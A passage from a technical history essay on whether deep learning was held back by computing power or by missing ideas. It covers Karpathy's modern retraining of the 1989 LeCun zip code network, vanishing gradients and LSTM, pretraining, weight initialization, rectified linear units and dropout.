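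These results support the sufficiency reading better than anything plain networks achieved on photographs, because their main idea, convolution, dates from the 1980s. But a traffic sign has a fixed design, and a CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide and usually has its object in the middle. ImageNet's photographs were larger and more varied, and the network that won the contest in 2012 used rectified linear units and dropout as well as convolution.

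## A 1989 network retrained with later methods and more data

Cireşan and colleagues ran old methods on new machines. In 2022, Karpathy instead tried newer methods on a reconstruction of the Bell Labs zip code network. He kept the network at its original size and changed first the training method and then the amount of data. His results, described in *Deep Neural Nets*, a post on the blog track of a machine-learning conference, give a rough idea of how much better the Bell Labs team could have done with the knowledge of 2022 and a computer from 1989.

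### Rebuilding the network

Karpathy believed that the original zip code images no longer existed, so he used digits from MNIST. He shrank them from 28 by 28 pixels to 16 by 16 and drew 7,291 at random for training and 2,007 for testing, the same numbers as in 1989. The 1989 paper left out details he needed, such as which feature maps in the first hidden layer fed into which maps in the second. He suspected that a square root sign was missing from the formula for the starting weights in his copy. For a unit with 25 inputs, restoring it makes the range of starting weights five times as wide.

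Karpathy also simplified the training by using plain gradient descent instead of the Bell Labs team's approximate form of Newton's method, which gives each weight its own step size.

Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop's main processor, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original training, which took three days on the Sun workstation. A powerful graphics processor was slower than the laptop, probably because the network was too small to use its full capacity. The rebuilt network misclassified 4.09% of the test digits and 0.62% of the training digits, compared with 5.0% and 0.14% in 1989.

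Other programmers have repeated this step, also with shrunken MNIST digits. The network in *LeNet-1* (raphaelsenn, 2025) misread 4.93% of its test digits, and a web demonstration, *LeCun 1989 CNN*, reports 4.19%. All three rebuilds used nominally the same method, so chance and the choices that the 1989 paper left open can change the result by most of a percentage point. *Schmidhuber Problems* (cybertronai, 2026) is a larger collection that re-implements, on a laptop, 58 artificial learning problems from Schmidhuber's papers, but it is meant to provide baselines for comparison with the originals. After his own rebuild, Karpathy changed the method.

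### What each change did

In the table, each row marked with a plus sign keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Training recipe | Training digits | Passes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 recipe | 7,291 | 23 | 0.62% | 4.09% |
| + new loss function | 7,291 | 23 | 0.00% | 4.38% |
| + new optimizer | 7,291 | 23 | 0.00% | 3.59% |
| + shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 1.70% | 2.19% |
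| + dropout and ReLU | 7,291 | 80 | 1.47% | 1.59% |
| 1989 recipe with more data | 50,000 | 100 | 2.03% | 2.74% |
| All the new methods with more data | 50,000 | not reported | 1.07% | 1.25% |

The 1989 network had one output for each digit, ranging from −1 to 1. Training pushed the correct output towards 1 and the others towards −1, with squared error as the loss. The error signal at an output y with target d is then proportional to (y − d)(1 − y²). The second factor is close to zero when y is near −1 or 1, even if the output is wrong. If the target is 1, an output of 0 gives a signal of −1, while an output of −0.99, about twice as far from the target, gives only −1.99 × 0.0199, or about −0.04.

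Karpathy replaced this with cross-entropy, the usual modern loss for classification. It converts the outputs into probabilities and sets the loss to −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct digit. The signal at the correct output becomes p − 1, which is strongest when p is near 0. With this loss, the network learned every training digit, but its test error rose slightly. It had already classified more than 99% of the training digits correctly before the change, so learning the rest helped little with new ones.

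The new optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients. A weight with steady gradients of 0.001 therefore moves about as far at each step as one with steady gradients of 0.1. AdamW also shrinks the weights a little at every step, which discourages overfitting. Karpathy pointed out that the switch to AdamW introduced this shrinking, and it may explain the lower test error better than the improved steps do, since the network already classified every training digit correctly. The Bell Labs procedure that Karpathy had left out also gave each weight its own step size, so the switch partly restored an older method.

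Next he shifted the training images at random by up to one pixel horizontally or vertically. Each digit can then appear in nine positions, so 7,291 digits become about 65,000 different images. This change produced the largest single improvement. It required more passes through the training data, but more passes alone had not substantially improved the original recipe.

Shifted copies could still help this convolutional network, even though it applied the same filters across the whole image. The filters moved two pixels at a time, so after a one-pixel shift they covered different patches of the digit. The last two layers also had separate weights for each position.

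The most useful of Karpathy's changes, shifting the images, relied on an idea that already existed in 1989. Karpathy wondered whether it was more recent, because the 1989 paper doesn't mention it. But in another experiment that year, LeCun turned 120 hand-drawn digits into 480 images by placing each in four horizontal positions. By 1995, LeCun and colleagues were using shifted copies to train LeNet-5.

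Finally he added dropout before the layer with the most weights, setting a quarter of the signals to zero at random. Zeroing signals does not suit units whose outputs range from −1 to 1, so he also replaced all the hidden units with rectified linear units (ReLU). Changing the units alone in the original network had brought no substantial gain, and he credited most of this improvement to dropout.

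Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. Normalizing the weights did not help much, and a transformer of about the same size did worse than the convolutional network. He noted that many other modern techniques, such as connections that skip layers, matter only in much larger networks.

The final recipe used 80 passes over the training data instead of 23. Karpathy estimated that training would take almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly twelve days on the 1989 workstation. Once trained, the network would have read digits as fast as before.

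### How much of the improvement is certain

A test on 2,007 digits cannot measure small differences. If a network's true error rate is p and the test has n digits, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.0409 × 0.9591/2,007) = 0.0044

for the rebuilt network, or 0.44 percentage points. A comparison between two networks has this uncertainty on both sides. The new loss and optimizer together lowered the error by 0.50 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.61 points, so they may have achieved nothing. The shifted images lowered it by 1.40 points, or 2.6 standard errors, which is probably a real gain. The 0.60 points from dropout and ReLU are only 1.4 standard errors. The whole improvement, from 4.09% to 1.59%, is almost five standard errors and can't reasonably be luck.

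These calculations treat the tests as independent, which is somewhat too cautious if the networks were tested on the same digits, because they would have misread many of the same ones. But the calculations also leave out chance differences caused by the random starting weights. Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, calculated that reliable comparisons at an error rate of about 1% require at least 10,000 test characters. MNIST has enough digits for a test that large, but Karpathy kept the test set the same size as in 1989. Le Cun and colleagues had become uncomfortable with the size of their zip code test set once their error rates approached 3%.

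Karpathy also appears to have judged each change by its effect on the same test digits. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) warns that tuning a classifier on its test data makes the reported error rate too low. The bias is probably small here because he made so few changes.

A bigger problem is that the MNIST digits are easier than the original zip code digits. According to Le Cun and colleagues, an automatic program had cut up about 2% of the zip code test digits so badly that they were unrecognizable or looked mislabelled. Two of the Bell Labs researchers misread 2.5% of the test digits on average, while the group estimated human error on MNIST at 0.2%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, also calls the postal digits a fair bit harder. Karpathy's 1.59% error rate would have been lower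 than the human error rate on the original test, so he could hardly have reached it there with the same methods.

He may not have needed a substitute dataset. A Stanford web page offers 7,291 training digits and 2,007 test digits from envelopes, supplied by the AT&T group, and describes an error rate of 2.5% as excellent. Florida State University hosts a copy with a note that the slant was removed from the digits, so they may differ slightly from the 1989 images.

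In *LeNet-1 with Keras (and PyTorch)*, the programmer auralius trained a similar network on these postal digits. It had nearly five times as many weights and used cross-entropy, an optimizer from the same family as AdamW, and rectified linear units, but no shifted images or dropout. It learned almost all the training digits and misread 4.2% of the test digits, against 5.0% in 1989. Its test error varied between 4.2% and 5.1% over the last ten passes and happened to be lowest at the end. This agrees with Karpathy's finding that the new loss, optimizer and units did little by themselves. Nobody seems to have published a test of all Karpathy's changes on the postal digits, which would be a better experiment.

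### Seven times as many digits

Karpathy also kept the original methods and increased the training set from 7,291 digits to 50,000. The test error fell by a third, from 4.09% to 2.74%. A rule of thumb cited in the 2007 comparison of digit readers is that ten times as much data halves the error. By that rule, the error would have fallen to about 2.3%.

With the new methods, the same extra data lowered the error only from 1.59% to 1.25%. That is seven fewer misclassified digits, a difference that could easily be chance. Shifted images and additional real ones both partly make up for a shortage of training data, so each helps less when the network already has the other.

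Le Cun and colleagues at Bell Labs wrote that they had been "starved for training data" when they worked on zip codes. LeNet 1, the smaller network they built next, misread 1.7% of the MNIST test digits after training on 60,000 others, also shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. So with eight times the data, a network of the period did about as well as Karpathy's did with the original amount and the methods of 2022. LeNet 1's somewhat different design probably explains part of its lead over the 2.74% error rate that Karpathy got with the old methods.

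Karpathy observed that more data would not have slowed the finished network. It would have slowed the training. A hundred passes through 50,000 digits requires 30 times as many presentations as in 1989, which would have taken about three months on the Sun. Fewer passes might have been enough, but even one run of 23 passes would have taken three weeks. The new methods gave a lower error with less than two weeks of computing.

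### Would he have needed a bigger computer?

Karpathy concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the network further. His results support this. When he trained the network on 50,000 digits with all the new methods, it misread 1.07% of the training digits and 1.25% of the test digits. These error rates are so close that even more training digits could not have helped much, and the network itself was probably too small.

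LeNet-5, which had about five times as many connections as the 1989 network, reached a 0.95% error rate in 1998 with 60,000 digits and the training methods of the time. Thirty-three years of better methods had therefore not made the small network more accurate than a larger one trained with 1998 methods. Training LeNet-5 took 39 times as much compute as training the 1989 network, or almost four months on the Sun. Le Cun and colleagues gave a similar figure of several months in 1995, but in 1998 they remembered it as several weeks.

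Karpathy chose to keep the network at its original size, but the computers of 1989 could have trained a larger one. With his recipe, a network with twice as many connections would have taken about 24 days to train, which a patient group could have managed.

For this task, the experiment is evidence against the view that better results required more computing power. The training recipe could have run on a 1989 workstation, and it cuts errors by about 60% on digits of equal difficulty, to roughly the level LeNet 1 reached with far more data. But the zip code network already worked in 1989, and poor digit reading was not what held the field back. A recipe for 16-by-16 images would not have reduced the years of computation needed to train on photographs.

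The results on the small dataset give less support to the view that more computing power would have been enough. Training ran three thousand times faster, finishing in 90 seconds, but produced the same mediocre network. Extra passes through the data did not help until Karpathy shifted the images. Defenders of the view could answer that the extra speed should go into a larger network, which he did not try. They could also argue that shifting images was an old technique that required only more computing time.

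*Revisiting ResNets* (2021), a similar study of a later design, concluded that training methods and scale can matter more than a network's architecture. It also cautioned that improvements in training tend to carry over to other tasks less well than improvements in architecture.

On the discovery reading, the question is how much computing it took to find the recipe. The five runs from the old recipe to the final one would have taken about four weeks on the Sun, and they take about a quarter of an hour on the laptop. Researchers in 1989 could run a workstation for four weeks, so lack of speed didn't prevent anyone from testing these particular changes. But Karpathy knew in advance which ones were likely to work. Someone who had to try a hundred ideas, at three days each, would have kept a workstation busy for ten months.

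Even with his knowledge, Karpathy may not have found the best recipe. Fortune (2026) described a system he later built, in which an AI agent runs training experiments by itself. It found 20 changes that, applied to a larger language model, sped up training by 11%. A similar search might bring the 1989 network's error below 1.59% without any more digits, and each trial would take only a few minutes.

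## Vanishing and exploding gradients: a barrier that was not about speed

The network that Karpathy retrained had only three hidden layers. Backpropagation often worked badly in plain networks with more layers. It also worked badly in recurrent networks that had to remember an input for more than a few steps, even on tasks that were easy for the computers of the time. Sepp Hochreiter, a student at the Technical University of Munich, worked out why in 1991.

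### Why the error signal shrinks or grows

For unit j, the error signal δ that backpropagation calculates is

δ_j = f′(x_j) × Σ w_ij δ_i, summed over all the units i that j feeds

Here x_j is the unit's total input, f′(x_j) is the slope of its activation function at that point, and w_ij is the weight from j to i. In a network with one unit per layer, the sum has only one term, so each layer multiplies the signal by one weight and one slope. After q layers,

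early signal = output signal × (w_1 f′_1) × (w_2 f′_2) × … × (w_q f′_q)

The slope of the logistic function, the S-shaped curve used in the 1986 networks, is never more than 0.25. If every weight is 1, each layer cuts the error signal passed backward through it to a quarter or less. After ten layers, at most 0.25^10 of the signal is left, which is less than one millionth. The gradient of a weight is proportional to this signal, so the weights in the early layers hardly change.

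The signal can also grow. If the weights are 8 and each unit's threshold keeps its total input near zero, the factor is 8 × 0.25 = 2, and ten layers make the signal 1,024 times larger. The weight changes then overshoot, so the weights swing back and forth without settling. Exploding gradients are easier to control, because a program can scale down any gradient above a set limit.

| Factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 100 layers |
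|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00000095 | 6 × 10^−61 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The problem is worst in recurrent networks, because each time step works like another layer with the same weights. An error that depends on an input 100 steps earlier has to pass back through 100 layers. Speech is usually divided into 100 slices per second, so 100 steps cover one second.

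Hochreiter presented this analysis in his 1991 diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* ("Studies of Dynamic Neural Networks"), which Schmidhuber supervised. His later paper *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* explains why the obvious remedies fail.

Larger weights don't solve the problem, because they tend to push a logistic unit towards the flat ends of its curve, where the slope is tiny. Suppose a unit's only input is another unit whose output is 1. With a weight of 1, the factor is 0.20. A weight of about 1.5 raises it to 0.22, the highest possible value, and a weight of 4 lowers it to 0.07. A larger step size doesn't help either, since it enlarges the corrections for recent inputs just as much as those for distant ones.

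Extra units add more paths for the signal, but the contributions of different paths can have opposite signs and cancel. Hochreiter derived an upper limit for a recurrent network of n logistic units whose weights are no larger than w_max:

|signal after q steps ÷ original signal| ≤ n × (n × w_max / 4)^q

With ten units and weights of up to 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.5. After 20 steps, at most about a hundred-thousandth of the signal is left. Small starting weights like these were common, so many networks began training unable to learn long delays.

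The derivation did not require a fast computer. Hochreiter also ran experiments for the thesis, on Sun workstations that he shared with higher-priority jobs, and some took up to a week. He wrote that limits on computing time kept him from comparing algorithms as fully as he wanted.

### A trade-off between remembering and learning

Three years later, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) argued in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that the property that lets an ordinary recurrent network hold information reliably also makes its gradients vanish.

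Their simplest example is a single unit that feeds back into itself. Its state at time t is

a_t = w × tanh(a_{t−1}) + h_t

where h_t is the input and tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If w is greater than 1 and there is no input, the unit settles at one of two values, one positive and one negative. It can therefore store one bit, such as which of two symbols came first, in the sign of its state.

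With w = 1.25, the unit's output settles at about 0.71 or −0.71. Near these values, each step multiplies a small change in the state by w × (1 − 0.71²), or 0.62. This makes the memory reliable, because a small disturbance from an irrelevant input dies away within a few steps. But each step backward multiplies the error signal by the same factor, so after 20 steps only 0.62^20, or about 0.00007, of it remains. A larger w holds the bit more firmly but makes the gradient vanish faster. At w = 2, the factor is 0.17.

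Near zero, the factor is 1.25, so the gradient doesn't vanish. But disturbances also grow by a quarter at every step, and a little noise can flip the sign. Bengio and colleagues proved a general version of this tradeoff for networks of any size that store information by settling into stable states. Such a network can resist noise or pass useful gradients back over long periods, but not both.

Bengio and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could learn to store the bit. The program had to adjust w and the first three inputs, and the remaining inputs were random noise. At the end of the sequence, the output had to be close to 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. With sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or w started small. When they fixed the noise level and started w at 1.25, training succeeded less often as the sequences became longer, until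 success was extremely hard.

They also tried other training methods on this task and two slightly larger ones. Giving each weight its own step size, as the Bell Labs team had done, consistently worked better than ordinary backpropagation, but the results still got worse as the delays grew. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a bad one, worked well on all three tasks but took about ten times as long to train as the other methods.

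So extra computation could solve these small problems if it was used to search at random instead of following gradients. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber later found that repeatedly setting all the weights at random until the network worked solved one of the tasks faster than any published method, including their own. Bengio told them that other input codes or kinds of noise might make guessing less effective. Guessing also soon becomes hopeless in larger networks. If each of 25 weights has to fall in the right tenth of its range, only one guess in 10^25 succeeds.

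Bengio and colleagues did not claim that long delays were impossible to learn. They noted that training on short sequences first helped a lot when the task had short versions. They also pointed out that deep feedforward networks might have a related problem, since a recurrent network spread out over time is a very deep network with shared weights.

### How long short-term memory works

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, started from the formula for the error signal. For a unit that feeds back into itself, the signal neither shrinks nor grows if

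f′(x) × w = 1

at every step. The simplest way to guarantee this is to make the unit linear, so that its slope is always 1, and to fix the weight of its feedback connection at 1. With no new input, the unit then keeps its value indefinitely. The 1991 thesis already included storage units and a chapter on constant error flow.

A bare unit of this kind works badly, however. Its incoming weight has to let the important input in and keep later ones out, and one fixed number can't do both. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict, because the stored value should affect the output at some times and not at others. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added two gates, which are ordinary logistic units that learn when to open and close. The resulting memory cell follows

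s_t = s_{t−1} + i_t × g_t

output = o_t × h(s_t)

where s is the stored value, g is the new information, i is the input gate, o is the output gate, and h is an S-shaped curve.

Suppose the first symbol in a sequence gives g = 0.8 while the input gate is fully open, so the cell stores 0.8. The next 99 symbols are irrelevant and give values of g between −1 and 1. If the input gate stays at 0.001, together they can change the stored value by at most 0.1. With the gate open, they would typically change it by five or six, and the 0.8 would be lost. The output gate later opens to let the network use the stored value. If the network's output is wrong, the error signal enters the cell and is multiplied by 1 at each of the 99 steps back, so it reaches the first symbol at full strength.

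This avoids the trade-off that Bengio and colleagues had found, because the input gate keeps disturbances out of the cell, so the cell doesn't need them to die away. The factor of 1 is exact only because the training program ignores any error signal that leaves the cell and would return through the gates. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried a few experiments with the complete gradient and found no significant difference, since the signals outside the cells vanished quickly.

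Memory cells need somewhat more computation than ordinary units. A cell with two gates replaces one ordinary unit, so a fully connected hidden layer may need up to nine times as many weights. But the work per weight at each step is about the same as in backpropagation through time, the usual way of training a recurrent network.

### Results on long delays

In one of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's tests, the network had to learn two sequences that differed only in their first and last symbols. To predict the last symbol, it had to remember the first. The methods they tested included real-time recurrent learning, which is another way of following the gradient, and the sequence chunker, an earlier invention of Schmidhuber's. They ran 18 trials of each method and stopped after 5 million training sequences "due to limited computation time".

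| Method | Steps to remember | Successful trials | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 78% | 1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | over 5 million |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | over 5 million |
| Sequence chunker | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
| Long short-term memory | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

The 78% is for the best of three step sizes, and the other two gave 56% and 22%. The older gradient methods usually succeeded with a delay of four steps but never with a delay of ten.

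The chunker used a stack of recurrent networks. Each learned to predict its next input and passed only the inputs it failed to predict up to the next network, which shortened the sequence. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (Schmidhuber, 2013) describes a 1993 experiment in which the chunker learned across 1,200 steps. But the chunker depends on predictable stretches in the input. When Hochreiter and Schmidhuber replaced the middle of each sequence with random symbols, it failed, while long short-term memory (LSTM) succeeded in every trial after an average of 5,680 sequences.

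A harder test used random distracting symbols and sequences of varying length. LSTM needed 30,000 training sequences for a delay of about 50 steps and 49,000 for about 1,000. The number of possible symbols, and so the number of weights, increased with the delay in these runs. When the longest delay was tested with only 50 distracting symbols, each appeared about 20 times per sequence, and training took 203,000 sequences. In another task, the network had to add two marked numbers that could be hundreds of steps apart. It learned this for sequences of 1,000 steps with just 93 weights, but needed 853,000 examples.

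LSTM could not easily learn tasks where remembering one of two inputs doesn't help without the other, and it could not count steps precisely enough to tell 99 from 100. All the tests used artificial sequences.

Ordinary computers could easily have run these experiments. At six operations per weight per step, learning the 100-step task took about 3 × 10^10 FLOP, half as much as training the 1989 zip code network. The Sun workstation of 1989 could have done it in a day and a half. Training on the 49,000 sequences with 1,000-step delays took roughly 2 × 10^12 FLOP, slightly less than training LeNet-5. Researchers who knew the method could therefore have solved the 100-step task years before 1997, while a much faster machine running the old method would probably still have failed.

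### Could faster computers have overcome the problem?

Longer training might make up for a signal that is weak but not zero. Suppose each layer cuts the signal to a quarter, and training time rises in proportion as the signal shrinks. Each extra layer then makes training take four times as long. AlexNet's processors were about four million times as fast as the 1989 workstation, or roughly 4^11. On these assumptions, 23 years of hardware progress would have allowed eleven more layers in the same training time. Learning across a delay of 100 steps would take about 10^60 times as much computation, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round the signal to zero anyway.

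The same rule suggests that more computing power could have overcome the failure at ten steps. Going from four steps to ten would take 4^6, or about 4,000, times as many sequences, or some four billion. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber could not have run that many, but the network was so small that a later computer could have. If the factor is 0.9 instead of 0.25, even 100 layers weaken the signal only about 38,000-fold. Faster hardware would have made up for that in under 30 years at the pre-2010 growth rate of training compute. So whether more speed is enough depends heavily on how close the factor is to one.

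Recurrent networks have another problem that longer training doesn't remove. They use the same weights at every step, so the gradient for each weight is a sum of contributions from recent and distant inputs. If a distant input contributes a millionth as much as a recent one, the recent one determines almost all of the change in the weight. Chance variation between examples can also hide the distant contribution. Averaging over N examples reduces that variation only by a factor of √N, so detecting a signal a million times weaker than the variation could take about a trillion examples. This may be why separate step sizes for each weight helped Bengio and colleagues only a little.

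Each layer of a feedforward network has its own weights, so stronger gradients in later layers don't drown out any weak ones in the first layers. A larger step size for the first layers can also partly compensate for weak gradients. Wide layers help too. If the weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.05, a layer of 2,048 logistic units multiplies the typical gradient by up to √2048 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.57. After seven such layers, up to about 2% of the gradient is left, and long training can make up for that loss.

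Cireşan and colleagues and Seide and colleagues both trained deep plain networks on graphics processors, which supports this reply. But both groups depended on starting weights large enough to keep the factor from being very small.

Much deeper networks needed another change in design. Schmidhuber's *2011* (2021) argues that the only really important task for convolutional networks around 2011 was to speed up known methods with graphics processors. But it also says that deep networks had at most a few tens of layers until 2015, when his group's Highway Network passed a hundred by applying the principle of LSTM to feedforward networks. A residual network, which he regards as a special case of the Highway Network, outputs x + h(x) from each layer instead of h(x). Each layer then multiplies the gradient by 1 plus the slope of h, so the factor stays near one if that slope is small.

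The sufficiency reading is therefore reasonable for feedforward networks of up to about ten layers with sensible starting weights, but almost certainly wrong for recurrent networks that must learn across long delays. The discovery reading is also weak here, since Hochreiter found the cause by algebra and the remedy needed only small experiments. At most, faster workstations might have shortened the six years between the thesis and the finished design.

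### From artificial tasks to speech and translation

LSTM became useful only long after it was invented. In 2009, twelve years after the paper, LSTM networks won three contests in reading connected handwriting. Schmidhuber called these the first official international pattern-recognition contests won by a recurrent network, and mentioned the faster computers of 2009 as part of the reason. In 2013 a stack of LSTM networks set a record on TIMIT, a standard speech-recognition test. That same year, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio's *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* still described vanishing and exploding gradients as widely known obstacles to training such networks properly.

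LSTM came into wide commercial use between 2015 and 2017, about 18 years after it was published. According to Schmidhuber, one of its inventors, it had by then greatly improved speech recognition on Android phones and translation by Google and Facebook, with more than 4 billion translations a day.

Faster hardware was only one of the changes. The 1997 cell could only add to its stored value, which is awkward for a continuous stream such as speech, where the network has to clear out old information. In 2000 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate, which multiplies the old value by a number between 0 and 1. In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues published connectionist temporal classification, a training method that lets a network learn from a recording and its transcript without anyone marking which moment of sound belongs to which letter. This made far more recordings usable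 as training data.

Neither invention obviously needed a fast computer, and both were available years before LSTM came into wide use. Training on real speech did need one. The Berkeley group's largest speech network of 1998 took three weeks to train on special hardware, and an LSTM with as many weights would have needed a similar amount of arithmetic for each pass through the same recordings. But the Cambridge group already had a recurrent network that recognized speech about as well as the Berkeley one. A group like that could probably have tried a modest LSTM on speech in the late 1990s, so the delay depended partly on who was still working on neural networks.

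## Rectified units, initialization, dropout and normalization: what each contributed

Memory cells dealt with vanishing gradients in recurrent networks, but feedforward networks with many layers remained hard to train. Between 2006 and 2015 researchers published several fixes, most of which take only a few lines of code that an old workstation could have run. If these fixes made deep networks trainable, the field may have lacked ideas more than computing power, unless researchers needed fast computers to find the ideas or to see that they were good.

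### Pretraining

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train a deep network one layer at a time, without labels. Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. The program puts an image on the visible units and switches each hidden unit on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its total input. It then uses the hidden units to reconstruct the image, and updates the hidden units once more. The weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j changes by

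change in w_ij = ε × (share of images with i and j both on − share of reconstructions with i and j both on)

If the two units are both on for 60% of the images but only 45% of the reconstructions, and the step size ε is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.015. Over many images, the reconstructions become more like the data. The states of the hidden units then serve as data for another machine, and this repeats for as many layers as the designer wants. The program then joins the layers into an ordinary network, adds an output layer and trains the whole network by backpropagation.

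In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) gave two reasons why this helped. The network learned faster because it started with sensible features, and it did better on new examples because it had learned mostly from the images rather than the labels. He added in his slides that it needed far fewer labelled images.

Removing the connections between hidden units, rather than better hardware, made this method practical. In the original Boltzmann machine of 1983, hidden units were also connected to each other, so the program had to keep updating them until their statistics settled. Hinton called these machines "just much too slow". Seventeen years later he realized that, without those connections, a single update of the hidden units was enough when an image was on the visible units. Schmidhuber's sequence chunker had already used layer-by-layer training without labels in 1991.

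Hinton said pretraining showed researchers, who had thought deep networks would never work, that they could work rather easily. In 2009 his students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed used pretraining to beat existing methods at recognizing fragments of speech sounds, and in 2012 Google put a pretrained system into production. Researchers then found other ways to set the starting weights and stopped using Boltzmann machines. Hinton called the machines "historical enzymes", because enzymes help a reaction along and are not needed once it is over.

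Other results suggest that pretraining was dispensable. Seide and colleagues had found that it improved a seven-layer speech network by only 0.3 percentage points. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) cites a 2007 experiment in which training the layers one at a time with labels also beat ordinary training, so learning from unlabelled data can't have been the whole reason pretraining helped. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) reported that deep networks of rectified linear units could reach their best performance without pretraining, given a large labelled dataset.

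Deep networks therefore mostly turned out not to need the method that revived them. This suggests that researchers before 2006 also lacked a reason to try deep networks, so an explanation based only on compute or only on missing techniques seems insufficient.

### Starting weights of the right size

A simpler fix is to choose better random weights at the start. Suppose a unit has n_in inputs that vary independently around zero with variance q, and its weights are random with variance v. Each product of a weight and an input has variance v × q, so their total has variance n_in × v × q. The tanh curve has a slope of 1 at zero, so for small totals the unit's output has about the same variance as its total. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by n_in × v. In the backward pass, a unit adds up error signals from n_out units in the next layer, and the same reasoning gives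 a factor of n_out × v. To keep the signal steady in both directions, the weights have to satisfy

n_in × v = 1 and n_out × v = 1

Both can hold only if the layers are equally wide. Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise for other cases:

v = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

They compared this with the then-common practice of drawing each weight evenly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. An even distribution between −a and a has variance a²/3, so these weights had n × v = 1/3. Each layer cut the signal's variance to a third and its typical size to 0.58 of its previous value. Five layers would leave about 6% of the signal, and 20 layers about one part in 60,000. For layers of 1,000 units, the new rule widens the range from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

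LeCun, Bottou and two colleagues had already recommended nearly the same thing in a 1998 tutorial, *Efficient BackProp*. They set the standard deviation of the weights to 1/√n_in, so that n_in × v = 1. This is identical to the 2010 rule when layers have equal width. The bad habit of using 1/√n as the limit of the weights' range, instead of as their standard deviation, may have begun as a misreading.

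Glorot and Bengio tested the rule on computer-generated pictures of one or two overlapping shapes. They could generate as many pictures as they wanted, so a shortage of examples could not explain a failure. With tanh units, the new weights kept the layer-to-layer ratio of the signal near 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the old ones. In networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, the error fell from 27.15% to 15.60% on the shapes, but only from 1.76% to 1.64% on MNIST. Fleuret's course slides, *Parameter initialization*, quote the paper's comparison of the new networks with a support vector machine. When both trained on 100,000 pictures of shapes, the support vector machine had an error of 59.47% and the network 50.47%.

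In a network with four hidden layers of the logistic units used in 1986, the outputs of the top hidden layer soon dropped to almost zero and stayed there for a long time. With five hidden layers, they never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the lower layers, which start out random, at first send up nothing useful, so training pushes the top layer's outputs towards zero. A logistic unit's curve is almost flat where its output is near zero, so hardly any error signal gets past it, whereas a tanh unit's curve is steepest at zero, so it can still learn.

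The remedy for this was old too, because the Bell Labs networks had used tanh-shaped curves from 1989. Glorot and Bengio also found that cross-entropy worked much better than squared error, and noted that others had observed this in 1988.

### Rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit outputs max(0, x), where x is its total input, so its slope is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. An active unit therefore passes the error signal back at full strength, while a logistic unit cuts it to a quarter or less. The weights also multiply the signal, so their size still matters. With random weights, about half of the units are off, and in 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues showed that the weights should have a variance of 2/n_in to make up for this, where n_in is the number of inputs to each unit.

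Kunihiko Fukushima used rectified units in a network for vision in 1969. But, as LeCun told Mitchell, Fukushima did not have backpropagation, so he could not train his later, multilayer network as a whole. LeCun also said that researchers in the 1960s were looking for a way to train several layers, and missed gradient descent mainly because their units were binary. The output of a binary unit jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so there is no slope to follow. Researchers in the 1980s solved this by using units with smooth output curves. A rectified unit, whose output has a sharp corner and no slope for half of its inputs, may have seemed like a step backwards.

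Kevin Jarrett, LeCun and two colleagues brought rectification back in 2009, using the absolute value of each output. They tested networks on photographs of about 100 kinds of object, with 30 training images of each, and found that rectification and local normalization mattered more than anything else they tried. With both, even a network with random, untrained filters classified almost 63% of the test images correctly. Vinod Nair and Hinton used max(0, x) in restricted Boltzmann machines in 2010, and Glorot, Bordes and Bengio used it in ordinary deep networks the next year.

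Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much training time rectified linear units saved. A four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 reached a 25% error rate on the training images six times as fast with rectified linear units as with tanh units. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with networks as large as those in the paper if they had used the older kind of unit.

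### Dropout

Hinton and four colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). For every training example, the program switches off each hidden unit with probability one half, so a unit can't learn a feature that is useful only when certain other units are on. After training, the program uses all the units but halves their outgoing weights.

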